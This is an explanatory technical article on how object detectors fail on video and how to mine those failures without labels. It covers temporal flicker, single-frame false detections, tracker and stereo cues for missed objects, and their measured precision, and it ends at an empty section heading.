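# Finding the failures of object detectors in unlabelled video without manual annotation

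## What object detectors output and why their answers change between frames

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a box for each object it finds. Each box comes with a class, such as car or person, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driverless cars, roadside cameras, robots and factory lines run detectors on video, often one frame at a time. Nobody has marked the correct boxes and classes on that video, so a detector can miss the same pedestrian for ten seconds while its output looks normal. Researchers have developed methods that search unlabelled footage for indirect signs of failure, such as a box that vanishes for one frame or detections that conflict with those from a second camera. Many of these methods exploit the fact that a detector's output can change from one frame to the next even when the scene has hardly changed.

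### From candidate boxes to a final list

A detector initially produces more boxes than there are objects, usually far more. The YOLO models ("You Only Look Once", a family of fast detectors that began in the mid-2010s) make predictions across the whole image in a single pass, and several boxes tend to land on the same car. Two filters then remove some of the boxes.

A detector discards every box whose score is below its confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold recovers more real objects but also lets in more false ones. The threshold can determine whether a detector appears to work at all. In *BleedOrigin* (2025), a study of locating bleeding sources in endoscopic video, YOLO models had near-zero accuracy at the default threshold of 0.25 and began to give usable results only at 0.01.

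A threshold also means that a small change in score can make a detection appear or disappear. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) gives an example with OWL-ViT, a detector that accepts class names as text. Given the word "human" and then "person", the model proposed the same box on the same photograph, with scores of 0.087 and 0.199. The threshold was 0.10, so only "person" produced a detection. In video, blur or a change of light can also move a score across the threshold. *COVTrack++* (2026) describes objects that look nearly identical in adjacent frames but are missed in some of them because their confidence fluctuates. This is usually called flicker, where a detection appears or disappears for one or a few frames while the scene hardly changes.

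Non-maximum suppression, the other filter, removes duplicate boxes. It keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the most confident box still left until none remain. In a crowd this can delete correct boxes, because the boxes of two people standing close together may overlap as much as duplicates do. *WUTDet* (2026), a ship detection benchmark, warns that the procedure is sensitive to its settings, which can hurt results in densely packed scenes. Some newer designs can skip this step. According to the review *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, updated September 2026), the larger YOLO27 models output a set of boxes directly, while the smaller ones can run with or without suppression.

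### Overlap, and what a labelled test set counts

Suppression and scoring both need a measure of how well two boxes coincide. The standard one is overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, share an area of 80 by 100, or 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so their overlap is 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67. The same shift reduces the overlap more for smaller objects, and two boxes of 20 by 20 pixels would not overlap at all.

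In a labelled test set, people have drawn the true boxes by hand. The evaluation goes through the detector's boxes from most to least confident and pairs each with an unused true box of the same class if their overlap reaches a limit, often 0.5. A paired detector box is a correct detection, an unpaired one is a false detection, and an unpaired true box is a missed object. At a limit of 0.5, the shifted box above counts as correct. *PTC-IoU* (Geng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scored detectors for roadside cameras at 0.7, which would make the same box a false detection and the object under it a missed one.

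Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall the share of real objects that it found. Both depend on the confidence threshold. Suppose a test set holds four cars and the detector returns five boxes:

| Confidence | Result | Precision down to here | Recall down to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | false | 0.67 | 0.50 |
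| 0.60 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | false | 0.60 | 0.75 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives perfect precision but finds only half the cars, while a threshold of 0.5 gives a precision of 0.75 and finds three quarters of them. Average precision removes the need to choose a threshold. Its simplest form averages the precision at each point where the detector finds a new car, counting zero for any car it never finds: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this figure over all classes. On COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, mAP is also averaged over overlap limits from 0.5 to 0.95 and usually given on a scale of 0 to 100. Sapkota and Karkee give preliminary COCO scores of 42.3 to 60.4 for the YOLO27 models at the usual image size.

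A single mAP figure can hide very uneven performance. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) reports an mAP of 43.4 for one version of DETR, an early transformer-based detector, but 61 on large objects and 21 on small ones. mAP also ignores time, so shuffling the frames of a video doesn't change the score. A detector that misses every pedestrian in one frame out of ten has the same recall as one that misses the same tenth of pedestrians in every frame, though the consequences on a road are quite different.

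### What a tracker adds

A tracker links boxes across frames that plausibly belong to the same object and gives them a lasting identity. A short chain of linked boxes is called a tracklet. This identity lets software keep following an object through a gap, where the detector misses it for some frames. *Albireo* (2026), a video detection system for small devices, fills brief gaps for established objects with boxes extrapolated from their earlier positions. In pilot runs, bridging gaps of 5 or 8 frames lowered accuracy because stale boxes stayed on screen. In *Drone Detection and Tracking with YOLO and a Rule-based Method* (2025), a simple tracker usually recovered 2 to 10 percent more drones than the detector alone.

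Most trackers get their boxes from the detector, so they are of limited use for checking it. The drone tracker waits for a first valid detection, so it never tracks a drone that the detector never finds. *Beyond Region Memory* (2026), a paper on locating the vocal cords in throat video, shows detector-dependent trackers drifting or losing the target when glare and rapid motion make the detector unreliable.

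### Labelled evidence of changing answers

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (ICCV 2021), Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues tested models on video frames that a person can barely tell apart. They drew one random frame, the anchor, from each video and took up to ten frames on either side of it, about 0.3 seconds each way. Because camera movement or a fast object can make neighbouring frames look different, four expert annotators reviewed 71,660 pairs. They discarded about one in five, either because the frames differed visibly or because the label was wrong. This left 3,139 anchors with a median of 20 similar frames each.

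The score then takes the worst case. For anchor $a_i$ with true label $y_i$ and lookalike frames $N_k(a_i)$,

$$\text{acc}_{pmk}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{b\in N_k(a_i)}L_{0/1}(f(b),y_i)$$

where $f(b)$ is the model's answer on frame $b$ and the loss $L_{0/1}$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model earns credit for an anchor only if it gets every lookalike right.

Shankar and colleagues ran 47 classifiers, models that name the object in a picture without drawing a box. Median accuracy fell by 16 points on the set they built from ImageNet-Vid and by 10 on the set from YouTube-BB. The best ImageNet-Vid classifier with training on public datasets fell from 84.8 to 70.2 percent. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images, held up much better, at 95.3 against 89.2. For three detectors they replaced each anchor with the neighbour that gave the lowest average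 precision:

| Detector | mAP on anchors | mAP on worst neighbours | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 (on a subset) | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 |

The drops were still 10.6 to 12.4 points when only the position of the box was scored, so the detectors misplace boxes as well as mislabel them.

These figures are worst-case drops, which can be large even when the error rate per frame is low, so they are easy to misread as flicker rates. A classifier that is right on every anchor frame and wrong on 1 percent of other frames, independently, would be right on all 20 neighbours of an anchor 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, of the time, a drop of 18 points. Real errors cluster in particular videos, so this calculation is only a rough guide. The pattern is somewhat helpful for anyone mining video, because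 most objects with an occasional error also have correct answers in nearby frames to compare it with.

Shankar and colleagues also tested whether visible differences between frames or video compression could explain the drop. Human review reduced the drop for one strong classifier by less than two points, so visibly different frames account for little of it. Compression is harder to rule out. Excluding one type of compressed frame reduced the drop from 14.6 to 10.2 points, but that test used 415 anchors instead of 1,109, and the drop may shrink anyway when there are fewer frames from which to pick the worst. They judged that compression was not a significant cause.

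They open by writing that flickering classifications have reportedly led to fatal collisions. They cite the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US transport investigators' report on the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The system did alternate between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object for about five seconds, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. But it combined radar and laser ranging, and a steadier image model would not have fixed its inability to classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

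### Why so little change is enough

Detections change partly because of how networks shrink an image. A convolutional network repeatedly condenses it, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. If the picture moves by one pixel, the blocks contain different pixels, so the network keeps different values. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, moved COCO images by at most one pixel on a black background and compared the best and worst scores they could reach by choosing a shift for each image. At an overlap limit of 0.5, the gap in average precision was 5.1 points for RetinaNet, 6.4 for Faster R-CNN and 8.1 for CenterNet. These gaps, too, are between best and worst cases, and the unshifted score lay roughly midway.

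Blurring the network's internal features before each shrinking step cut the gap by only about 30 percent in the two retrained detectors. Another suspected cause was the coarse grid on which detectors predict boxes, but a CenterNet with a grid as fine as the input image still had a gap of 7.6. The problem persists in newer architectures. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested transformer classifiers on images shifted by a few pixels or by fractions of a pixel, and a design built to resist such shifts consistently beat the standard ones.

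### Newer measurements

*Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around road users, using labelled driving data from Waymo. Its Stability Index takes each labelled object in two consecutive frames, removes the object's true motion, and compares the confidence, position, size and heading that the detector returned in each frame. Steady output scores 100. The detectors scored between 80.5 and 84.9 on vehicles and between 62.0 and 74.7 on pedestrians.

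Across the eleven detectors, Wang and colleagues' vehicle scores show a correlation of about 0.8 between stability and accuracy, with one camera-and-laser model, TransFusion, as the clear exception, although they saw no evident correlation themselves. Their training experiment is better evidence that one can improve without the other. They trained one detector to give consistent answers on pairs of frames, and as they widened the maximum interval between the paired frames from 0 to 16 frames, stability on vehicles rose from 85.4 to 86.0 while accuracy fell from 75.6 to 74.5.

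*AegisBench* (2026) reports that YOLOv11's recall fell from 0.89 to 0.00 on aerial search-and-rescue images with artificial darkness, blur and similar damage. The remaining boxes stayed close to their original positions, with a stability of at least 0.78 throughout, so detections usually disappeared without first drifting off the person. The exception was blur on a second dataset, where the few remaining boxes did drift.

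### Failure without labels

Measuring every drop and gap above required someone to label the correct answers. On new footage without labels, one has to infer failures from another measurable signal that tends to accompany mistakes.

*TRIM* (2026) points out two problems with using low confidence, the obvious signal, to find failures. Detectors make wrong predictions with high confidence, and a missed object may leave no candidate box with a score to inspect. A confident box on one car gives no information about a second car that the detector missed.

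Change over time is a better candidate signal for missed objects. It relies on an assumption that *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (2019) states, that objects move smoothly and do not pop in and out of existence. However, it cannot reveal an object that the detector misses in every frame. An early stability measure, the fragment error of *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016), illustrates this. For each labelled object, the measure divides the number of switches between found and missed by the number of frames minus one. Over eleven frames, an object found in every other frame has ten switches and scores 1, the worst possible score, while an object found in every frame and an object found in none both score 0.

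That last case is a consistent failure, a mistake the detector repeats in every frame or view, so there is no inconsistency to reveal it. Comparing two runs of a detector does not solve this problem either, because agreement in *LexiDet-OVD* stays high when both runs miss the same object. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that their label-free check can give persistent errors a good score.

The mining methods therefore produce flags, which are boxes or frames marked as suspected failures before anyone has checked them. A person can measure a method's precision by checking what share of its flags are real failures. Measuring its recall, the share of all real failures that it flagged, also requires counting the failures it missed, so someone has to label footage that the method did not flag.

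## Detections that appear or vanish for a single frame

A box that appears in only one frame is among the easiest signs of a detector error to compute. If a face detector finds a face in frame 200 and nothing at the same spot in frames 199 and 201, there was probably no face. In *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection*, Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues (2018) used this idea to collect hard examples, which are image regions that a detector gets wrong or nearly wrong and are therefore useful for retraining it. Collecting them by hand is slow because, at the error rate Jin and colleagues considered typical, a person would have to look through about 1,000 images to find each false detection.

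### Flagging an isolated detection

The procedure needs only a trained detector and ordinary video:

1. Run the detector on every frame and keep the boxes with a confidence of at least 0.8.
2. For each of these boxes, look for the same patch of image in the five frames before it and the five after. In each frame, enlarge the box by 100 pixels and search that region for the best match. This is template matching.
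3. Reject any match with a similarity below 0.5, on a scale where identical patches score 1, because something may have covered the object. The remaining matches form a tracklet.
4. Compare the tracklet with the detector's own boxes in the neighbouring frames. If the largest overlap is below 0.2, flag the original box as a false detection.

Suppose a face detector returns a box of 60 by 60 pixels on an actor's raised hand, with a confidence of 0.91. With a margin of 100 pixels on each side, the search region in the next frame measures 260 by 260 pixels. The best match for the hand lies 8 pixels to the right, with a similarity of 0.83. The detector's only box in that frame is on the actor's face. It measures 100 by 120 pixels and covers a 28-by-20-pixel corner of the hand's new position, so the overlap is 560 / (3,600 + 12,000 − 560) = 0.04. Three frames later, the hand has turned so far that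 the best match scores only 0.4, and the method discards it. If no other frame gives an overlap of 0.2 or more, the method flags the hand.

The box on the face has matching boxes in the neighbouring frames, so the method treats the face as real. Jin and colleagues call such a box a pseudo-positive. To retrain on false detections, they kept only frames with at least one pseudo-positive and at least one flag.

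Template matching compares pixels and doesn't depend on the detector, so it can follow a hand as easily as a face. The method looks for the missing second detection at the location of the match. The confidence threshold can cause mistakes, though. If a real face scores 0.81 in one frame and 0.79 in its neighbours, the first step deletes the neighbouring boxes and the remaining detection looks isolated. The method usually misses a false detection that lasts for two frames, because the box in each frame matches the one in the other.

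### Objects that vanish for one frame

If a detector finds a pedestrian in frames 198, 199, 201 and 202 but not in frame 200, the pedestrian was probably in frame 200 too. To find these cases, Jin and colleagues linked detections into tracklets, using a method from earlier work on faces in films, and searched the tracklets for single-frame gaps.

Such a flag is wrong if a lamppost or another person briefly hid the pedestrian. The search also covers only very short gaps, because finding objects the detector loses for longer requires a full tracker.

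### How often the flags were right

For faces, Jin and colleagues used 101 sitcom episodes, the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* and 89 YouTube videos of events such as debates and choir practices. For pedestrians, they used 40 YouTube videos filmed from cars or on foot. The detector was Faster R-CNN, a design from 2015. They checked samples of the isolated detections by hand, and compared the flags from *Hannah* with existing annotations of every face in the film.

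| Isolated detections | Flags checked | False detections | Ambiguous | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 511 | 453 | 42 | 89% |
| Pedestrians | 328 | 244 | 21 | 74% |
| Faces in *Hannah* | 234 | 187 | not counted | 80% |

The ambiguous faces were turned far from the camera or largely hidden. Only 16 of the 511 flagged faces were clearly real. The share was much larger for pedestrians, where 63 of 328 flags, nearly one in five, fell on a real person. This is probably because a small or distant pedestrian scores above 0.8 only occasionally, and then looks exactly like a false detection. The *Hannah* figure is somewhat uncertain because, according to Jin and colleagues, the film's annotations are not always consistent.

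Flags for vanished objects were more reliable. In samples of 300 frames, 94 percent of the vanished faces and 83 percent of the vanished pedestrians were real objects that the detector had missed. These flags rest on more evidence, because the detector has to find the object with some confidence both before and after the gap.

These percentages all measure precision. Jin and colleagues did not report recall, even for *Hannah*, where the annotations would have let them count the false detections that the method failed to flag.

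### Retraining on the flagged frames

Jin and colleagues improved the network by adding the mined frames to the training set with the pseudo-positives as their labels. The flagged box has no label, so the network treats it as background. They had first tried training the network on the background of each mined frame, including the flagged box, while it learned what objects look like from labelled images, but this did not help. They added frames with a vanished object to the training set as ordinary images, with the missing box filled in.

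They tested this on Caltech Pedestrians, a labelled dataset of video filmed from a car in city traffic. Its usual score is the log-average miss rate, where lower is better. This is the share of pedestrians that a detector misses, averaged over a range of permitted false detections per image.

| Training of Faster R-CNN | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.83% |
| Same data, longer training | 22.4% |
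| With mined false detections | 18.78% |
| With vanished objects | 19.44% |
| With both | 18.72% |

Longer training alone accounts for 1.4 points of the gain, which leaves about 3.6 for the mined false detections. Adding vanished objects to them made almost no difference. In another control, the detector was trained on the same frames, but with every confident detection labelled as real, including the isolated ones. It improved only slightly on the baseline, so most of the gain came from treating the isolated detections as errors, not from the extra video.

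The results were quite different on WIDER Face, a benchmark of labelled photographs. The scores are average precision on its three difficulty levels, and higher is better.

| Training of Faster R-CNN | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 0.910 | 0.852 | 0.493 |
| All confident detections labelled as real | 0.829 | 0.790 | 0.434 |
| With mined false detections | 0.909 | 0.853 | 0.494 |
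| With vanished objects | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.492 |
| With both | 0.921 | 0.864 | 0.497 |

The mined false detections gave no real gain over longer training, even though the face flags were more precise than the pedestrian flags. A gain from retraining is therefore a poor measure of how good the flags are. Retraining with the isolated detections labelled as faces made the detector considerably worse, which is further evidence that most of them were errors.

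Retraining helped better detectors less consistently. SDS-RCNN was among the best pedestrian detectors of the time, and mining with it produced 2,191 frames with isolated detections and 177,563 with vanished objects. Retraining on the isolated detections removed some false detections but also lowered recall. Retraining on vanished objects alone gave the best miss rate, 8.71 percent, and adding the isolated detections raised it to 9.12 percent. There is only one result per setting, so this 0.4-point difference could be due to chance.

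A plausible cause of the lower recall is that only pseudo-positives in the mined frames have labels, so the network learns to treat as background any pedestrian that the detector missed or found with a confidence below 0.8. Jin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an earlier experiment supports it. In *Large-Scale Object Discovery and Detector Adaptation from Unlabeled Video*, Ošep, Voigtlaender and colleagues (2017) retrained a detector on tracks from driving video and took background examples only from the road surface and from structures more than 2.5 metres above the ground. Pedestrian detection became significantly worse when they also allowed background examples from the area in between, where people walk.

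The mined face examples made RetinaNet, another newer detector, perform slightly worse. RetinaNet's training puts extra weight on examples that the network gets wrong. Jin and colleagues suggested that these include mislabelled examples, so even a few incorrect flags could do harm.

They also trained separate detectors for two COCO classes, dogs and trains. Average precision on the test images rose from 25.3 to 26.4 for dogs and from 33.2 to 33.7 for trains. The dog experiment gives an idea of how much video the method needs. Fifteen hours, or 1,296,000 frames, yielded 2,611 frames with both a flag and a pseudo-positive, about one in 500.

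### Most errors need not flicker

Jin and colleagues expected isolated detections to be errors because an object such as a hand looks like a face only from certain angles, and a small movement is enough to break the resemblance. They say in a footnote that they do not claim that most false detections are isolated. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 false detections in a video, 100 of which last a single frame, and 15 detections of real faces also last a single frame. The method would flag 115 boxes with a precision of 87 percent, close to the figure for faces, but would miss 90 percent of the false detections.

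A detector may mistake a face on a poster for a real face in every frame where the poster is visible. Because the false box has matching boxes in neighbouring frames, the method treats it as a pseudo-positive instead of flagging it as an error. Retraining on it then reinforces the mistake.

In *Watch and Learn*, Misra, Shrivastava and Hebert (2015) trained car detectors for surveillance video from only 21 labelled boxes. They ran the detectors on new video, discarded detections that were inconsistent over time, tracked the rest and used the results to train further detectors. But the training set had no background examples from the same cameras, so the detectors also learned from things near cars, such as yellow stripes and road dividers. The resulting false detections stayed in place from frame to frame, so they passed the consistency check.

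To remove consistent errors, Misra and colleagues compared each detection with known cars by colour and shape, using different image features from the detector's. They reasoned that a detector's mistakes depend on its features, so a check based on other features should make different mistakes. After 30 rounds, a detector trained on the resulting labels had an average precision of 17.7 out of 100, compared with 1.4 without this check. The gap may not be as large for a modern detector, which probably makes far fewer consistent errors than detectors trained on 21 boxes. A temporal check would still miss the consistent errors that remain.

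### Other methods that learn from tracks

The idea of using a track to correct a detector predates both projects. Kalal, Matas and Mikolajczyk developed it in work on following a chosen object through a video, which led to their system Tracking-Learning-Detection (2012). Jin and colleagues describe an early version from 2010 that uses the object's path through the video to correct the labels of image patches, then retrains a classifier on them. Tracking-Learning-Detection also treats the area around the tracked object as background. Misra and colleagues point out that this fails when the area may contain unlabelled objects of the same kind, as in a full car park.

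A detector can also retrain on its own confident detections without tracking, but this helps much less. When Ošep and colleagues tried it on driving video, performance hardly changed. Training on tracks improved pedestrian detection but made car detection worse, because the detector was already very good at cars and the tracks contained errors. Adding labelled images of cars to the training data mostly prevented the decline.

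*Automatic Adaptation of Object Detectors to New Domains Using Self-Training* (RoyChowdhury et al., 2019), by some of the team behind the 2018 method, concentrated on vanished objects. It adapted a detector trained on clear daytime driving images to rain, fog and night. The new training labels came from the detector's confident boxes and from objects that a tracker kept following when the detector missed them. RoyChowdhury et al. discarded tracklets shorter than 10 frames as likely false detections, whereas the 2018 method would have searched these for hard examples. They found that the tracker's examples helped, as did soft labels, which give the network a degree of confidence to learn instead of a yes or no.

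### Whether current detectors still flicker

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Albireo*, the video system that fills brief gaps with extrapolated boxes. *Albireo* tested YOLO11x, YOLO26x and the transformer-based RF-DETR-Large on 200 dashcam clips. In 56 to 61 percent of the frames on which the detector ran, at least one established object had no matching detection, although the detector had recently found it with a confidence of 0.5 or more.

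This is a share of frames, not objects, so it overstates how often any one object vanishes. With ten objects in view, each with an independent 9 percent chance of going unmatched, at least one would be unmatched in 61 percent of frames. The system filled a gap in 96 percent of frames in a dense city clip but in only 4 percent in a sparse highway clip. The clips also run at 5 frames per second, so the detections on either side of a one-frame gap are 0.4 seconds apart, long enough for another car to hide the object. In Jin and colleagues' dog videos, which ran at 24 frames per second, they would be less than a tenth of a second apart.

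But many of the unmatched objects were probably still visible. With YOLO26x, filling the gaps raised average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 from at most 0.578 to 0.617. If most of the objects had disappeared, the extra boxes would have counted as false detections and tended to lower the score. The size of the gain is less certain, because the version that filled gaps also ran the detector on more frames. YOLO26x alone, run on every frame, scored 0.609.

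When a detection vanishes only because its score fell below the threshold, *COVTrack++* can recover the discarded box by linking it to an object in earlier frames.

*Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026) offers some evidence that such repairs don't help much. It tested several temporal corrections to RF-DETR's output, including averaging scores over time and carrying boxes from one frame to the next, and none improved on single-frame detection. The best one more than doubled the number of boxes and changed mAP from 0.8866 to 0.8863. But the detector's training data included the test images, so it may have missed few insects for the corrections to recover.

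Standard test scores do not settle the matter, because Sapkota and Karkee note that most YOLO benchmarks still use individual images. The recent results also concern vanished objects far more than isolated false detections. The precision figures for isolated false detections, 74 to 89 percent, still come from Faster R-CNN in 2018. Anyone who uses a newer detector can update these figures with fairly little work, since the original hand checks covered only 839 flags.

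## Missed objects found by tracking and by a second camera

A search for single-frame gaps won't catch a detector losing a car for two seconds. A tracker can cover a longer gap because it keeps following the car's image patch after the last detection. A second camera can also reveal a miss, since the detector may find a car in one image but not in the other. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) used both ideas to search driving video for missed cars without labels.

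They left out false detections, partly because test drivers notice many of them anyway when the vehicle brakes or swerves for no reason. The detectors of the time also missed far more cars than they falsely detected.

### Tracks without a matching detection

The first cue is temporal. The detector runs on every frame, and a tracker called MDP links its boxes into tracklets. When the detector returns no box for a car that it found earlier, MDP can still estimate the car's current position. The system then matches the tracklets to the detections in the current frame and treats every unmatched tracklet as a suspected miss.

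The pairing uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to match two lists at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of a pair is 1 minus its overlap, and a pair must overlap by at least 50 percent. Suppose two cars stand close together, and their tracklets overlap the detector's boxes as follows:

| | Detection 1 | Detection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracklet A | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Tracklet B | 0.65 | 0.22 |

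The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with detection 2 and B with detection 1, because their combined overlap is 1.25, compared with 0.92 for the other pairing. Neither tracklet becomes a suspected miss. If the system instead took the pair with the highest overlap first, it would match A with detection 1, leaving B with an overlap of only 0.22, and B would look like a missed car.

Many suspected misses are still not real misses. The tracker may have two tracklets on one car, and a single detection can match only one of them. A tracklet's box may also become so loose that it overlaps the correct detection by less than half. If the detector once mistook a hedge for a car, the tracker may keep following the hedge after the detector stops making that mistake.

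### Boxes shifted from one camera to the other

The stereo cue uses two cameras mounted side by side. The same car appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference, called disparity, shrinks with distance:

$$d=\frac{fB}{Z}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $Z$ the distance to the car. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a car 10 metres away shifts by 35 pixels and a car 50 metres away by 7 pixels.

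A matching algorithm estimates the disparity of each pixel by comparing the two images, without recognising objects. The system takes the median disparity inside each box from the right camera and shifts the box by that amount into the left image. The median works well because a box usually contains some background. If 60 percent of the pixels show the object at a disparity of 35 and the rest show background at 5, the median is 35 but the mean is 23. The system treats a shifted box as a suspected miss if it doesn't match any detection in the left image.

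Disparity errors can produce a suspected miss for a small car even if the detector found it in both images. An error of 12 pixels reduces the overlap for a box 100 pixels wide to 88 / 112 = 0.79, which still counts as a match. For a box 30 pixels wide, the same error reduces the overlap to 18 / 42 = 0.43, which is too low to match. A false detection in the right image can also produce a suspected miss, as can a car that another object hides from the left camera only.

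Unlike the temporal cue, the stereo cue needs no earlier detection, so it can find a car that the detector misses in every left image, as long as the detector finds it in the right image.

### Filtering the suspected misses

To remove the wrong suspicions, Ramanagopal and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 30. They trained a separate forest for each cue and detector. It uses these features of a suspected miss:

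- its horizontal and vertical position, width and height, relative to the image
- its confidence
- the number of detections that overlap it, with their median overlap and median confidence
- the same three figures for other tracklets or shifted boxes that overlap it
- for the temporal cue only, the length of the track

The overlap features help identify duplicates. If a suspected miss overlaps a confident detection by 45 percent, it is probably a loose box on a car the detector has already found. For the temporal cue, the features that mattered most were overlap with other tracklets, their confidence, and the position and size of the box, while track length mattered less.

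The forest learns from labelled examples, which came from a game engine that can record where every car is. Ramanagopal and colleagues generated 104 driving sequences with 80,655 pairs of stereo images. They used 12 sequences to train the tracker and the forests, and the other 92 to test them. They had trained the detectors on separate images from the same game. The system therefore relies on labels, but it doesn't need hand-drawn boxes from the video it searches.

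### Results on labelled driving video

The tests ran three detectors from 2015 to 2017 (SSD, Faster R-CNN and RRC) on real driving video from KITTI and on the game sequences. The table gives average precision for suspected misses rather than for cars. Without the filter, the system flags every suspected miss and doesn't rank them, so average precision is the share of them that are real.

| Cue | Detector | KITTI, unfiltered | KITTI, filtered | Game, unfiltered | Game, filtered |
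|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Temporal | Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Temporal | RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Stereo | SSD | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Stereo | Faster R-CNN | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Stereo | RRC | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The filter helped in every case, and it worked on real video even though it was trained only on game sequences. It helped least with RRC, the best of the three detectors, because most of RRC's suspected misses were real even before filtering. With the temporal cue, every score was lower on the game sequences than on KITTI, probably because the game sequences include many small and heavily occluded cars that the KITTI evaluation ignores. With the stereo cue, the differences between the two datasets were smaller, and RRC's filtered score was higher on the game sequences.

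The score of 0.94 is calculated only from missed cars that the cue had already picked out, so it doesn't mean that the system found 94 percent of all missed cars. Like the precision figures for single-frame flags, it doesn't measure how many failures the method overlooked.

The effect on the detector's own results is more informative. Ramanagopal and colleagues added the flagged boxes from both cues to the detections on KITTI and calculated the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. They accepted an overlap of 50 percent instead of KITTI's usual 70, because tracking and shifting can make boxes less accurate.

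| Detector | F1 without flags | F1 with flags | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 69.63% | 73.85% | 4.22 |
| Faster R-CNN | 80.15% | 81.02% | 0.87 |
| RRC | 83.95% | 87.52% | 3.57 |

Faster R-CNN gained less than a point, even though the filter scored 0.92 on the detector's suspected misses from temporal cues. So the flags can be quite reliable and still recover only a small part of what the detector missed.

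Errors in KITTI's labels complicate all of these figures. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that the original labels missed 41.5 percent of the objects in a reviewed sample of 600 KITTI images. The evaluation counts a flag on a real but unlabelled car as wrong, so the true precision may be higher. However, KITTI has separate labels for still images and for tracking, so the rate of missing labels may be different in the tracking sequences that Ramanagopal and colleagues used.

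The two cues mostly found different errors. For RRC on KITTI, the temporal cue flagged 1,335 errors and the stereo cue 1,509, with 493 in common. On the game sequences, the temporal cue flagged 13,205 and the stereo cue 8,572, with 2,637 in common. This is good evidence that a second camera finds errors that tracking misses. But the comparison on the game sequences treated two flags as the same error only if their boxes overlapped by at least 70 percent, so a loose tracklet and a badly shifted box on the same car could count as two errors. This would make the cues look more different than they are and distort any estimate of the total number of errors based on how many the cues share.

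### Counts by weather and place

Ramanagopal and colleagues then ran the system on real, unlabelled video from the Oxford RobotCar dataset, after training the detectors, the tracker and the forests on KITTI. With RRC, the system flagged 6,272 errors in overcast images and 5,798 in about the same number of sunny images. All three detectors found fewer cars on Oxford than on KITTI.

They also mapped the errors. They used the vehicle's recorded positions to divide the route into small areas, and calculated the average number of temporal flags per frame in each. Several intersections had about twice as many flags per frame as others that looked similar. On KITTI, where laser range data were available, they could place each flagged car in a particular lane.

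Detectors plausibly fail more often in some places than in others. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) started from a similar conjecture about models that steer a car, and named heavy traffic, complex intersections and bad weather as likely causes of failure.

But the number of flags is not a reliable measure of the number of failures. The temporal cue can flag a car only after the detector has found it at least once. A detector that finds fewer cars starts fewer tracks, so it may collect fewer flags even as it misses more. Suppose 100 cars each stay in view for 20 frames:

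| | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|
| Cars found at least once | 100 | 20 |
| Frames in which each of these is found | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Misses that the tracker can flag | 200 | 200 |
| Misses of cars never found | 0 | 1,600 |
| All misses | 200 | 1,800 |

If the detector finds each of these cars in its first frame and the tracker never fails, there are 200 flags both times, even though there are nine times as many misses at night. The 8 percent difference between overcast and sunny images could therefore mean that the detector did worse under cloud, or that it found more cars there that it could later miss. Each kind of weather also had only three recordings, made on different days and possibly in different traffic.

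The maps have the same weakness. If the detector fails at the same rate everywhere, an intersection with twice the traffic will have about twice as many flags per frame. A single parked car that the detector keeps losing while the camera vehicle waits at a red light can add dozens of flags. Trackers also confuse one car with another more often at crowded intersections, so a larger share of the flags there may be wrong. Dividing by the number of tracked cars would correct for traffic, but not for cars that the detector never found. The maps are still useful for choosing where to label video, and the labels would then show whether the detector does worse there.

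### Objects the detector never finds

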